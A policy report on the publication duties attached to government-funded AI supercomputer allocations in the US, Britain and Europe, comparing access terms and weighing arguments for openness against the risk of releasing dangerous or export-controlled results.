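# Publication requirements on government-funded AI computers and the risk of publishing dangerous research

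## Government-funded computing for AI research

Several governments pay for supercomputers designed for artificial intelligence and give researchers time on them, mostly free of charge. In return, they very often require the researchers to publish their results. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, found that the most common conditions were open publication and the use of particular licences. Most projects can easily meet the publication requirement. A team that has trained a model to forecast sea ice, for example, wants to publish anyway. But some AI research produces results that could help a person do serious damage, and some falls under export controls, the laws that restrict which goods and technical knowledge may go abroad. A researcher who has agreed to publish and then obtains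 such a result may be unable to keep that agreement without breaking the law or risking serious harm.

"Compute" is the AI field's term for computing capacity: the chips, the software that runs them, and the buildings, cables and cooling around them. The most important chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games but also suit the parallel arithmetic used to train AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses *public compute* for policies that spend public money to give particular groups access to this capacity; below, the term means the capacity itself. European governments mostly buy the machines, while Chinese cities offer vouchers that cut a user's costs by 40 to 50 per cent, and India subsidises the purchase of GPUs. Public bodies bought many of the first supercomputers and have long used such machines for work on weather and climate. Governments have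 only recently begun to buy them specifically for AI and to seek start-ups as users alongside academics.

### Why universities need it

Companies own the largest AI computers. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, has 200,000 AI chips, according to *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful public machine in Europe, has about 24,000, and the British government's flagship has 5,448. A single university department has fewer still.

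British government guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, refers to an "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI. According to the summary of the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, the United States has a shortage because the number of researchers who rely on shared machines and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment. Funders have an interest in reporting a shortage, and the gap in chip counts is stronger evidence than their descriptions.

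According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees, most researchers and start-ups need a small cluster of GPUs and some help using it, not thousands of chips at once. Even modest projects can use a lot of computing time, which computing centres measure in GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour). *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes an example application from a team that needed roughly 500 GPU hours to train its model once and planned about 200 training runs. On a single chip of the same type, one run would take about three weeks and all 200 would take more than eleven years.

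### Three systems

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is mainly a clearing house that connects researchers and teachers with machines at university supercomputing centres and with services that companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the machines, five of which together hold 1,360 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, about a quarter of the British flagship's count. The list also includes several thousand older or more specialised processors. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies listed, so a grant can also consist of credit for using a commercial model.

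NAIRR's users must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the machines do not require US citizenship. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners since 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, presumably because this figure includes classroom use. When the pilot had made some 340 awards, UIDP, an American association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at another $80 million a year.

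In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to set up a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award covers a national portal, training, user support and coordination among the providers, and marks NAIRR's move from pilot to permanent service. New machines arrive separately, including Nexus, an NSF-backed AI supercomputer that Georgia Tech (2026) opened to researchers across the country in October.

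Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) owns its hardware, which is at two sites. The flagship, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At Cambridge, a machine called Zenith has replaced Dawn, which supported over 350 research projects free of charge, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Academics, companies and public bodies may apply to use the system. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, puts the first stage of investment at £250 million and reports a pledge of more than £1 billion to expand the system, which the government wants to be twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

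The European system is the largest of the three. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools money from the European Union and participating countries. It has bought twelve supercomputers. Eleven are running, and the twelfth, Alice Recoque, is still to come in France. JUPITER ranks fifth in the world on the November 2026 list that EuroHPC reproduces, and machines in Finland, Italy and Spain are also in the top twenty. According to its report *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025), EuroHPC gave 2,334 projects more than 145 million node hours in its first five years as an independent body. A node is one server in a supercomputer and often contains several GPUs, so node hours must be converted before they can be compared with GPU hours.

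EuroHPC has organised 19 "AI Factories" around some of these machines, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help small companies and researchers use it. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger, industry-led facilities, on which public bodies would buy time (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*). Interface judges the existing factories well suited to research and to training medium-sized models, but doubts that they can do much for commercial AI.

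### From proposal to final report

An allocation is a grant of computing time, not money, for a stated project and period. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes clear that applicants should already have funds for the research itself.

A NAIRR applicant submits a proposal of at most three pages that sets out the scientific goal, a plan for making the results public, a calculation of the computing time needed, and the team. Applicants must also declare any restrictions on the project, such as export-controlled code or confidential health data, and must give team members' citizenship where a federal facility requires it. At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. A committee representing every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and may reduce the time awarded. Applicants receive a decision within three months, and setup takes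 another one to three weeks. Projects have twelve months to use the time, twice what NSF allowed in 2024, and must submit brief progress reports and a final report.

In Britain, the application route depends on the size of the request. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* (UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder) lists up to 10,000 GPU hours for newcomers, up to 20,000 for small companies, and between 50,000 and 1.4 million for large scientific projects. The largest allocation equals about 160 GPUs running continuously for a year.

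Applicants for large projects judge one another's proposals, reading up to five each. According to the guidance to the *AI open access call* of 2026, officials then sort the proposals into three tiers, give computing time to the top tier first, and share what remains among the middle tier by a partly random draw. One of the four criteria covers ethical and responsible research, including how the team will manage the issues its research raises. Winners receive an offer letter with the terms, which they accept by logging in.

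EuroHPC's route for AI in science is quicker. EuroHPC JU (2025) promises access within a month of each cut-off date, after a technical check and peer review, and allocations last six months. According to EuroHPC JU, users of the AI Factories must acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that share the results, and submit a final report.

Two features of this procedure matter if a project produces a dangerous result. First, the final report goes to the funder and is separate from publication, so a team could in principle give the funder a full account and publish only a partial one. Second, reviewers see a plan, and the team accepts the terms before it has run anything. If a result turns out to be dangerous, the team learns this months later, after it has used its computer time. By then some of the project is already public, because NSF posts each NAIRR project's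 title, abstract and leader's name on the pilot's website.

### What a project can publish

A rule requiring teams to publish their results is complicated because an AI project can produce at least five kinds of output, and a team can make each one more or less public.

| Output | What it is | What "publishing" it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A written account of the methods and findings | Printing every step, or printing the findings with some steps left out |
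| Code | The programs that the team wrote | Posting the source for anyone to reuse, or releasing only a finished tool |
| Dataset | The material used for training or testing | Open download, access on application, or a description of data that stay private |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Letting anyone download them, or letting people query the model while the numbers stay on the developer's server |
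| Evaluation result | A measurement of what a model can do | Giving the score alone, or the score with the test questions and the model's answers |

Model weights are the output least like an ordinary publication. Readers of a paper must still do the work themselves, whereas anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without permission. Interface mentions two models trained on public computers, a Swiss model with 70 billion weights and TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion that was trained partly on JUPITER. In a competition begun in 2023, EuroHPC and the European Commission gave four start-ups 8 million GPU hours, and the winners were to release what they made through open-source channels.

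A requirement that research be open can leave unclear how much a team must publish. Suppose a team tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack and publishes the score but withholds the questions and the model's best answers. Other researchers can cite the finding but cannot check it. Whether the team has met the requirement depends on how the funder words it and how strictly the funder reads it.

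### Dual-use research and hazardous capability

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful or military purposes. A more accurate wind forecast is a mild example, since it can help farmers decide when to spray and artillery crews aim. Read strictly, the definition covers most of engineering and much of mathematics, so calling a result dual-use is little help in deciding whether to withhold it.

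A hazardous capability is much rarer. It is an ability of an AI system, or a piece of knowledge, that could materially help someone cause mass harm. For example, an AI system would have one if it could find unknown faults in a power grid's software and exploit them without human help. Whether the help is material depends on what the person could already do. The artillery crew has its own forecasts, so the better one adds little, whereas the power to black out a region would add a great deal to what an untrained person could do.

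Most of the work on these machines is far from dangerous. British examples include research on cancer vaccines, sea ice and fusion energy. But governments have also invited projects in fields where publishing the results can be dangerous. In *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the British government sought projects for Isambard-AI in four areas, including AI for biosciences and AI for defence and national security. The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, gave priority to safety research, including work on making models less vulnerable to attack, which is hard to do without studying successful attacks.

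A funder may demand openness and also expect researchers to withhold dangerous results. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* commends partnerships that are "as open as possible and as secure as necessary", but this refers to choosing and vetting collaborators, not to handling a worrying finding. NAIRR asks for open results and, in the same three-page proposal, a note of any export-controlled code. Whether such requests conflict in a particular case depends largely on what the team has promised. Some conditions only bar projects whose results cannot be published, and these apply when projects are selected. Others oblige the team to publish once the work is done, when it may already have a dangerous result.

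## What the access terms say about publishing results

An *admission rule* is a condition that only screens projects at the start, while a *duty to publish* obliges the team to make its results public afterwards. Suppose a team halfway through its allocation finds that its model can break into the control systems of water plants. The team can keep the finding to itself if it came in under an admission rule, because it qualified in good faith and has promised nothing more. If it accepted a duty to publish, withholding the finding would break the agreement.

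Few operators separate the two this clearly. Some combine them in one sentence, and some use different wording in their contract, policy and web page.

### The American programmes

The first call from the NAIRR Pilot, in 2024, contains both conditions in a single paragraph. It expects teams to publish in the open scientific literature or release their results some other way, and it adds that all results "must be open and publishable". "Publishable" reads like an admission rule, because results can be fit for publication without ever being published. "Open" is harder to satisfy without releasing the results, so on a strict reading teams have a duty to release them. The slides that Michael and Middelkoop presented in September 2025 support the strict reading, since they require results to be "actively shared with the community".

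Later wording is slightly more flexible. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its researchers, reproduces a version that also asks teams to make all project "products" public, "to the extent possible". The guide does not define products, but the word presumably includes code, datasets and model weights. A team that publishes its paper but withholds its model weights could rely on the phrase "to the extent possible". It is unclear whether the phrase also qualifies the expectation to publish results, because it follows a comma at the end of a sentence that covers both results and products.

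Reviewers do not score the publication plan in a NAIRR proposal. Their six criteria cover the project's fit with NAIRR's themes, its readiness and feasibility, its need for the machines, the team's experience and the estimate of computing time. The 2025 instructions also invite applicants to declare restrictions on "proprietary datasets or outputs", even though the programme wants every result open. This suggests that the operators expect some projects to produce things they cannot fully release.

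ACCESS is the older NSF programme, which allocates time on university supercomputers to every field of research and supplies some of NAIRR's machines. Company researchers who apply "must be prepared to publish" in an open scientific forum, and ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work. Applicants from unusual fields get almost the same instruction. The requirement concerns applicants' intentions when they apply, so it is almost purely an admission rule. ACCESS also checks on output during a project. It releases half of the project's computing credits at the start and the rest only after a progress report of up to three pages. The report should identify any publications in preparation, but a team with none can still file it.

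The Department of Energy runs the most powerful American computers open to outside scientists, and its centres' terms vary more than one would expect. NERSC, its centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, supports research "intended to be published in open scientific journals". NERSC's January 2019 policy prohibits proprietary results and bans export-controlled code and data, though a later passage allows export-controlled material with prior written approval. The ban exists because of export law, and that law's exemption for published research explains much of the ban's logic.

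The contract for free access to NERSC, the *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), is milder still. The user's institution signs it, and it does not require the user to publish. Each side must send the other a copy of any publication 14 days in advance for review and comment, but neither has a veto. The user may not label data from the project as proprietary, and must deliver a closing report that contains nothing proprietary. A team that obtains a dangerous result at NERSC may therefore leave it unpublished without breaching the contract. But the team does not fully control the result, because the government receives "Unlimited Rights" in technical data that the project produces, including the right to disclose them for any purpose. The Department of Energy, which also looks after nuclear weapons, is unlikely to publish a dangerous finding, but the government has the legal right to do so.

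This contract follows a template used across the Department of Energy. A laboratory may make small changes, but it cannot alter the publications clause without approval from a department contracting officer. The 14-day exchange is therefore national policy rather than a Berkeley practice.

The largest allocations come from INCITE, which awards up to 60 per cent of the time on the Energy Department's leading machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. INCITE charges nothing for non-proprietary projects, whose users are "expected" to publish in open, peer-reviewed literature. This is weaker than NAIRR's "must" but goes further than NERSC's contract.

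INCITE is also less strict than NERSC about controlled inputs. According to INCITE (2024), using export-controlled software or input data does not by itself make a project proprietary, so a team can run controlled code free of charge and still be expected to publish the results. INCITE asks applicants to flag sensitive material at every stage, including output data and anything derived from them. The centre then agrees on a level of protection, and the project pays for any protection beyond the usual. These arrangements cover how a team stores sensitive output, but not whether the team may decline to publish it.

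Of the American terms, those of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the Energy Department's centre for nuclear energy research, contain the firmest promise to publish. Each user of the INL computers agrees to the sentence "I will use best efforts to publish the results". The results may go to a scientific journal, a significant industry journal or conference proceedings, and the user must notify the laboratory when they appear. This duty binds the researcher personally, whereas the agreement at NERSC binds an institution. A team whose paper every journal rejects has still used "best efforts", but it is much less clear that a team that decides not to write the paper has done so.

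The Idaho laboratory's priority is nuclear energy, which overlaps with military work more than nearly any other civilian science. Because of this overlap, the laboratory keeps certain things off the machine, above all classified information, and prohibits any transaction that would violate export controls. It asks for best efforts to publish everything else.

### Isambard-AI

British users face the most demanding terms. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* become a contract with the user's institution when a user clicks to accept or starts using the system. Users of Isambard-AI undertake to "disseminate the useful results acquired from all research" on the machine to the public and to others who could benefit. They must also keep the research from serving "private or commercial consumption or gain". The undertaking does not apply to Isambard 3, the conventional supercomputer that the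 same document covers.

The terms do not define "useful" or name anyone to judge which results qualify, so the user decides first. A team could argue that a working recipe for an attack is useful mainly to attackers and so falls outside the promise, but defenders would find it useful too. A second clause, under the heading on subsidy control, omits the word "useful": "all results must be freely made available for wider societal benefit". Under that clause, the team would have to argue that the recipe is exempt because releasing it brings society no benefit. The release may well bring no benefit, but the exemption is a strained reading of a sentence that begins with "all results".

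The clause on useful results comes from the grant under which UKRI paid for the machine. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces parts of that grant, including a term that makes both Bristol and UKRI responsible for ensuring that their users promise to disseminate useful results. Bristol can change its own access terms by posting a new version online, but it could not drop this promise without UKRI's agreement.

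The same grant terms leave intellectual property with whoever creates it. They also require the parties to raise ethical issues with the proper body, and describe running AI supercomputers as an emerging area with ethical and legal challenges. The ethics requirement applies only to the "Project", which the definitions limit to buying, running and managing access to the machine. Users' own research is expressly outside the Project, so the requirement does not cover dangerous results from that research.

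Bristol's terms, which include the promise to disseminate, also make the user "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export controls and with the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a British law on the acquisition of sensitive companies and assets. This responsibility covers any output of the project and everyone who gets access to the system. Users may also process material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a British government marking for information whose release could cause harm, if they apply adequate controls themselves.

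The terms contain no rule for choosing between these clauses. If export law forbids a release, the law takes priority, because English courts do not enforce a promise to break the law and the terms themselves require lawful use. The user must still work out alone whether the law applies, and Bristol accepts no liability for a wrong answer. The conflict is harder to resolve for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material. A project that legitimately uses it may produce results that the team should not release, although the team has agreed to make all results freely available.

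Results that are dangerous but legal to publish cause the most trouble, because the national security clause gives users no reason to withhold them. The best argument for withholding them comes from the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*. Users must make every reasonable effort to ensure that the knowledge they gain serves the purposes listed there, which include research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". A team could argue that publishing a method of attack would defeat that purpose. The argument is fair, but it relies on a general statement of aims, and lawyers usually give more weight to a specific promise, such as the promise to publish.

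The schedule also lists the government's AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, among the bodies the machine should serve. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, so it has more reason than most users to keep some results private. The published clauses contain no separate dissemination rule for the institute.

### British calls open to companies

Bristol's terms prohibit all commercial use, but UKRI offers Isambard-AI to companies. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, updated in October 2026, describes a Rapid Access route that gives small and medium-sized businesses computing time to develop AI products "prior to market launch". Developing a product for sale conflicts with Bristol's ban on commercial use. The *AI open access call*, which closed in July, admitted industry alongside universities.

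Neither call mentions a duty to publish. But Bristol presents its access terms to every user who first requests access, so a start-up on Isambard-AI appears to accept both those terms and the ones in UKRI's offer letter. Bristol's terms allow a written agreement to vary which projects qualify, but include no such provision for the ban on commercial use. UKRI's offer letter probably prevails for these awards, since otherwise a firm would breach its contract by doing what UKRI selected it to do, though a start-up's lawyer would still want that confirmed in writing.

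The two sets of terms also deal with subsidy law differently. Bristol's general terms put the free release of results under the heading on subsidy control. The open access call instead caps the share of a company's eligible project costs that the free computing may represent, at 70 per cent for a small firm doing a feasibility study or industrial research and 35 per cent for a medium-sized firm at the later stage of experimental development. Universities face no such cap. It looks as though companies meet their obligations by spending their own money and universities by sharing their results. In its general guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government asks every project to aim for benefits within the country, and a private product can meet that test.

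Companies now account for a sizeable part of the demand. The government's Sovereign AI fund, which invests in British start-ups, awards its portfolio companies up to 1 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, totalling over 67 million GPU hours, and lists cybersecurity tools among the things applicants want to build. A firm that builds a tool for finding software faults may therefore be free to keep it private, even though an academic doing the same work on the same chips has promised to share it.

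### EuroHPC

EuroHPC gives free access for open science and expects publication in some of its access modes. It does not require AI Factory users to publish every result. The strongest European condition is the open-source release that EuroHPC required from the winners of its 2023 competition, because such a release can include a model's weights. Nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them, whereas a researcher can correct or retract a paper.

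### Paying to keep results private

Several operators offer *proprietary access*, which lets users pay for computing time and keep most of their results private. INCITE charges proprietary projects the full cost of their computing time and requires the same peer review and reporting as for other projects. NAIRR has no price list of its own and refers applicants who expect to produce commercially valuable intellectual property to whichever of its computing providers can accommodate them.

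NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) requires some of a project to become public, even though the customer pays in advance and declares that none of the money is federal. The title and scope of the work can be released, and the customer must deliver a final report with no proprietary content. For each proposal, the customer and the laboratory also agree on a "meaningful list of research results and data" that will be public, and they negotiate what counts as meaningful.

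The customer must then mark each confidential document and remove its files before the agreement ends. The government gains unlimited rights in any data the customer leaves on the machine, except what remains in backups.

A university team with a dangerous result would struggle to use this route. Most academic teams depend on federal grants, and the agreement rules out federal money. The agreement also protects trade secrets developed at private expense, such as design procedures and manufacturing methods, and a publicly funded discovery that a certain model can plan a cyberattack does not qualify. Finally, the customer arranges payment and the list of releases before the work starts, so a team that finds something alarming in the ninth month of a free allocation has already accepted the open terms.

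A company that did pay could keep a dangerous result secret by leaving it off the list. This protection would be a side effect of commercial secrecy, and it would last only as long as the company wanted, because the agreement does not stop it from publishing the result later.

### The terms compared

The table sets out the American and British terms for research users, with NERSC's paid access for contrast.

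| Terms | What must be public | Strength of the wording | Who decides | Exceptions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Pilot | All results, and products "to the extent possible" | "Must" for openness, "expected" for publishing | Reviewers at entry, then the team | Commercial intellectual property, through individual providers | None in the call |
| ACCESS | The work, in an open forum | Applicant must be "prepared to publish" | The programme's Allocation Coordinator | None | No progress report, no second half of the credits |
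| NERSC, free access | Title and scope | Intention to publish, with no duty in the contract | NERSC and the Energy Department | Paid access | Loss of access, administrative or legal action |
| NERSC, paid access | Title, scope and an agreed list of results | Contractual | NERSC and the customer together | Data that the customer marks as proprietary | Termination |
| INCITE, free access | Results, in peer-reviewed literature | "Expected" | The team, then reviewers at renewal | Paid access | Suspension for breaking the terms of use |
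| INL | Results, in a journal or proceedings | Promise of "best efforts" | The user | Inventions, until a patent filing | Disabled account, administrative or legal action |
| University of Bristol, Isambard-AI | "Useful results" in one clause, all results in another | Contractual undertaking | The user, then Bristol and UKRI | None | Suspension, termination, a claim for losses |

None of these terms contains an exception for results that are dangerous to publish. The drafters foresaw only commercial reasons for withholding a result. Idaho's terms go furthest, requiring users to disclose an invention to the government and protect it until someone can file a patent application. The laboratory therefore requires temporary secrecy from the same people who have promised to use their best efforts to publish. A similar clause for findings that could help an attacker would have fit beside this one.

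A team with a dangerous result would have to rely on looser wording in the access terms, and how freely it could withhold the result would depend on the machine. At NERSC it could choose not to publish, while at INCITE that would go against an expectation. A NAIRR team could withhold its weights under "to the extent possible", but would have a harder time withholding the result itself. The Idaho and Bristol terms leave the least room to withhold anything. NAIRR has also begun a pilot for research on sensitive data, NAIRR Secure, but it is more about keeping a project's inputs confidential than about the danger of its results.

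The American terms come closest to addressing dangerous results in a clause of both NERSC agreements, which forbids using the laboratory's computers to design or develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The clause rules out a weapons programme, but it is much less clear how it applies to a safety researcher who wants to measure whether a chatbot gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and whose test records would contain the chatbot's answers. A cautious administrator might read the ban as covering those records, while a more relaxed one would say that the project measures a model and develops no weapon. Under either reading, the clause covers what users do on the machine and doesn't address publishing the results.

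### Enforcement

The written terms give operators plenty of power over users. The University of Bristol may suspend a user who seems to be breaking the terms and raise the matter with the project's leader, and it may close the account for a material breach. It may also sue for losses, including damage to its reputation. NERSC can withdraw access for any reason. Its users have no expectation of privacy, since it monitors activity and may open any file. INCITE can suspend accounts. At ACCESS, the Allocation Coordinator is responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rules.

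The published policies record no case of an operator punishing a user for failing to publish, though they do record enforcement for other reasons. After a July 2025 NSF notice on research security, ACCESS has been terminating the accounts of users with links to certain foreign entities. It also no longer processes new requests from researchers without an institution. INCITE reports that it has declined to renew some multi-year projects, often because their scope had changed or they had made too little progress.

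An operator would also have trouble noticing a breach. Progress and final reports list what a team has published, so they wouldn't show that it had withheld a result. Most projects leave some results unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or a dull outcome, so a team that published one paper from its allocation and withheld one finding would look like any other.

Bristol's terms also make publishing riskier than withholding in one respect. The user must indemnify the university against third-party claims arising from the user's work on the system, and the university limits its own liability in most cases to £1,000. If a team published a dangerous method and a victim sued, the team's institution would bear the cost, even though the same contract required the team to publish. If the team withheld the paper, Bristol would find it much harder to show a loss.

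The more likely consequence of not publishing is a weaker case for more computer time. INCITE's reviewers check whether a project seeking renewal has met its milestones, and ACCESS treats scholarly output as one of the end goals of its reviews. A researcher who needs another allocation next year therefore has a practical reason to publish something, though not necessarily the dangerous results.

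## Reasons for requiring publication

A funder would need to know why it requires publication before adding an exception for dangerous results to its access terms. If the aim is to let other scientists check the work, a private inspection might be enough. If the aim is to stop a company from profiting at the public's expense, secrecy may do no harm as long as the company doesn't use the result.

### What the public pays for

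The simplest argument is that taxpayers buy the machines, people who pay for research should benefit from it, and publication is how they benefit. Davies and Vipra (2025) reason in roughly this way in *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They suggest that users might have to publish their findings and share their trained models, but could still build commercial products on them later. Funders could also require safety testing. Davies and Vipra warn, however, that overly strict requirements could deter valuable research.

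*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) makes the argument in economic terms. Scientific knowledge is often a public good, meaning that everyone can use it and one person's use does not diminish it. Because its producers earn little from it, they need outside support, usually from governments. On this account, publication is part of what the government pays for, since a finding kept secret is not a public good.

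The third premise is the weakest. Research can also benefit taxpayers through a cheaper medicine, a new employer or a repaired fault in hospital software, none of which requires a paper. Supporters of publication can reply that a paper reaches people no official could have identified in advance, such as a student who finds a new use for the method ten years later. That reply works for most research, but it fails when the unforeseen readers include someone who wants to attack a hospital, because publication then harms the people who paid for the work. The argument therefore supports publishing most results, but not necessarily right away. A paper on a software fault still reaches the public if it appears a year later, after engineers have repaired the fault.

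### Free computing time as a subsidy

Computing time has a market price, so a government that gives it to a company is in effect giving the company money. If commercial providers charge £2 per GPU hour, a start-up that receives 200,000 free hours saves £400,000 that a competitor would have to spend. British subsidy control and the European Union's state aid rules restrict such subsidies because favouring selected firms can distort competition. Publication spreads the benefit, because competitors also get what the start-up made. This is presumably why the University of Bristol's terms put the free release of results under the heading of subsidy control.

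If the subsidy argument is applied strictly, recipients must promptly release whatever they produced with the computing time, and a paper alone will seldom be enough. If the start-up publishes a paper but keeps the model weights, a competitor must still spend £400,000 to train a similar model. If the start-up releases the weights a year late, it has had a year's advantage.

Davies and Vipra use the term "value capture" for the wider danger that public investment mainly benefits private interests. The firmest proposal for preventing it is in *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Its principle of "conditional computing" would attach rules to public investment in AI wherever possible, so that scarce computing time serves public goals such as openness. Under a second principle, "reciprocity", anyone who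 benefits from public AI resources should ensure that derivative products follow the same principles, one of which is the release of model weights, architecture and documentation under open-source licences. Read literally, reciprocity would stop a company from selling a closed product that uses its openly released model, which Davies and Vipra would allow.

But governments can limit the subsidy without requiring publication. They can charge the full cost, as INCITE does for proprietary projects, or cap the subsidised share of a firm's costs, as UKRI does. They could also take a share of the profits or the company, although Davies and Vipra found that funders rarely do. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, wants conditions on all public support for AI, but the conditions it names concern accountability, climate and labour.

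A government can also choose to let firms use public computers for free. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) draws on interviews with ten organisations in Poland, including five start-ups and the operator of GAIA, an AI Factory in Kraków that had not yet opened. According to GAIA's coordinator, Marek Kasztelnik, an exemption in European law lets small firms use the half of the factory's capacity that EuroHPC funds for free. Poland had not yet settled the rules for the half it funds itself. GAIA takes no share of the intellectual property its users create.

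Supporters of requiring publication can answer that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Charging full price keeps out the small firms that the programmes want to attract, cost caps require audits, and an exemption leaves the private advantage in place. But enforcing a publication condition also takes resources.

The subsidy argument counts against secrecy only when secrecy gives someone a private advantage. A firm that discovers a dangerous capability in its model and neither publishes nor uses the finding gains no advantage over its competitors, but a firm that keeps the finding secret and sells a security product based on it does gain one. A university group that sells nothing gains no market advantage from secrecy.

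### Checking the work

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, many of which they can detect only if they can see what the researchers did. Baker (2026) applies this point to security in *Europe and Open Source AI*. Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla project, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that closed systems hide mistakes and leave users to trust a brand.

Existing publication requirements may not be enough to let outsiders check a study. According to *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), a paper can meet every existing openness requirement even though nobody outside can download, inspect or rerun the model at the centre of its analysis. A team meets the requirements by depositing its data, releasing its code and making the article free to read. If a company owns the model and runs it on its own servers, it can alter or withdraw the model a week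 later.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan also compared the funding acknowledgements of 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 with the way each paper used AI models. Papers that reported company cloud credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to rely on a model with downloadable weights. Papers that reported donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to do so. One plausible reason is that researchers can spend credits only on the vendor's own platform, while they can run any model they choose on a supercomputer. Both associations are small, and the one for credits shrinks to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance when the analysis includes only papers with complete country data. But NAIRR provides both kinds of support under the same publication rule, and the rule may lead to less checking of projects that run on credits.

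The main objection is that models can be checked without being published. A few experts with full access can examine a model more thoroughly than thousands of people with only the paper. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, favour openness but acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims from published weights alone, and would also need the training data and the later training methods. They suggest that governments could make access for auditors a condition of public funding, keep a copy of each version of a model, and separate the operators of the computers from the organisations under examination. These measures would work even if nobody else could download the model. *Making Models That Matter* (2026), on models in biology, suggests that controlled access may be more responsible when a model depends on sensitive or proprietary material.

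A weakness of private checking is that someone must choose the checkers. A funder that has spent millions on a project may prefer sympathetic reviewers, and a small panel can miss an error that an outside reader would spot.

If teams can choose what to withhold, they can describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one. This argument comes closest to justifying a rule that teams publish everything. Suppose a team tests a safety method on ten models and it fails on seven. If the team reports only the three successes because the failures "could help attackers", readers will think the method works. To avoid being misled, readers need to know that the method failed on seven of the ten models, but not which prompts defeated it. The argument therefore supports publishing a complete account of what the team tried and how often it succeeded, with some details left out.

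### Offsetting the power of a few firms

A final argument for requiring publication is that it could reduce everyone else's dependence on the handful of companies that control the most capable AI models. Models that anyone can download and run offer an alternative, and public computers can help produce them, but only if users release the models.

In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds, then lifted the controls within weeks. Baker treats the episode as evidence that governments outside Europe can cut off Europeans' access. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that researchers in poorer countries had also become more dependent on companies' models. Among papers that actively used a model and whose authors all worked in the Global South, the share using one available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4 per cent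 in 2018–2022 to 10 per cent in 2023–2025.

Advocates propose several conditions in response. Sieker and colleagues want there always to be at least one fully open-source model that closely matches the best proprietary ones. They would guarantee computing time to projects that also open their training data. They place a government supercomputer only at the third level of their six-level scale of how public an AI system is, partly because its openness is unclear unless access comes with conditions. Tan and colleagues say governments should encourage or require private companies to commit to openness, safety and community control. They add that model weights are of little use to people who cannot afford to run them, so governments should also pay for the computing needed to run models.

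Baker's proposal, the most detailed, would require publicly funded AI projects to meet the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, which covers weights and code but does not require the release of all training data. Projects that released more would receive more funding and computing time. Baker also wants safeguards to keep publicly funded work serving the public if a company buys or restructures the organisation that owns it.

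Sceptics can point out that companies already release open models, and that these are often better. Baker reports that on 14 July 2026 the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many AI models, were all open models from Chinese firms. Tan and colleagues found that in early 2026 a small model in Meta's Llama family had about 6 million downloads a month, while a comparable one from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had 170,000. But they also cite a model for matching sound with text that had 14 million downloads a month and came from LAION, a non-profit group that relied on public supercomputers. They also stress that companies can stop releasing models whenever they like, and cite reports that Meta's Llama 4 would be the last of its line.

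A more awkward objection is that openness may strengthen the firms it is meant to offset. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers' datasets, tests and training techniques also improve the closed models of large companies, which need not release anything in return. Reciprocity would help where a company copies a model under a licence, but not where its engineers read a paper and reuse the idea, because copyright does not protect methods. Tan and colleagues respond by asking for more public infrastructure, which would help open projects compete but would not stop the free-riding.

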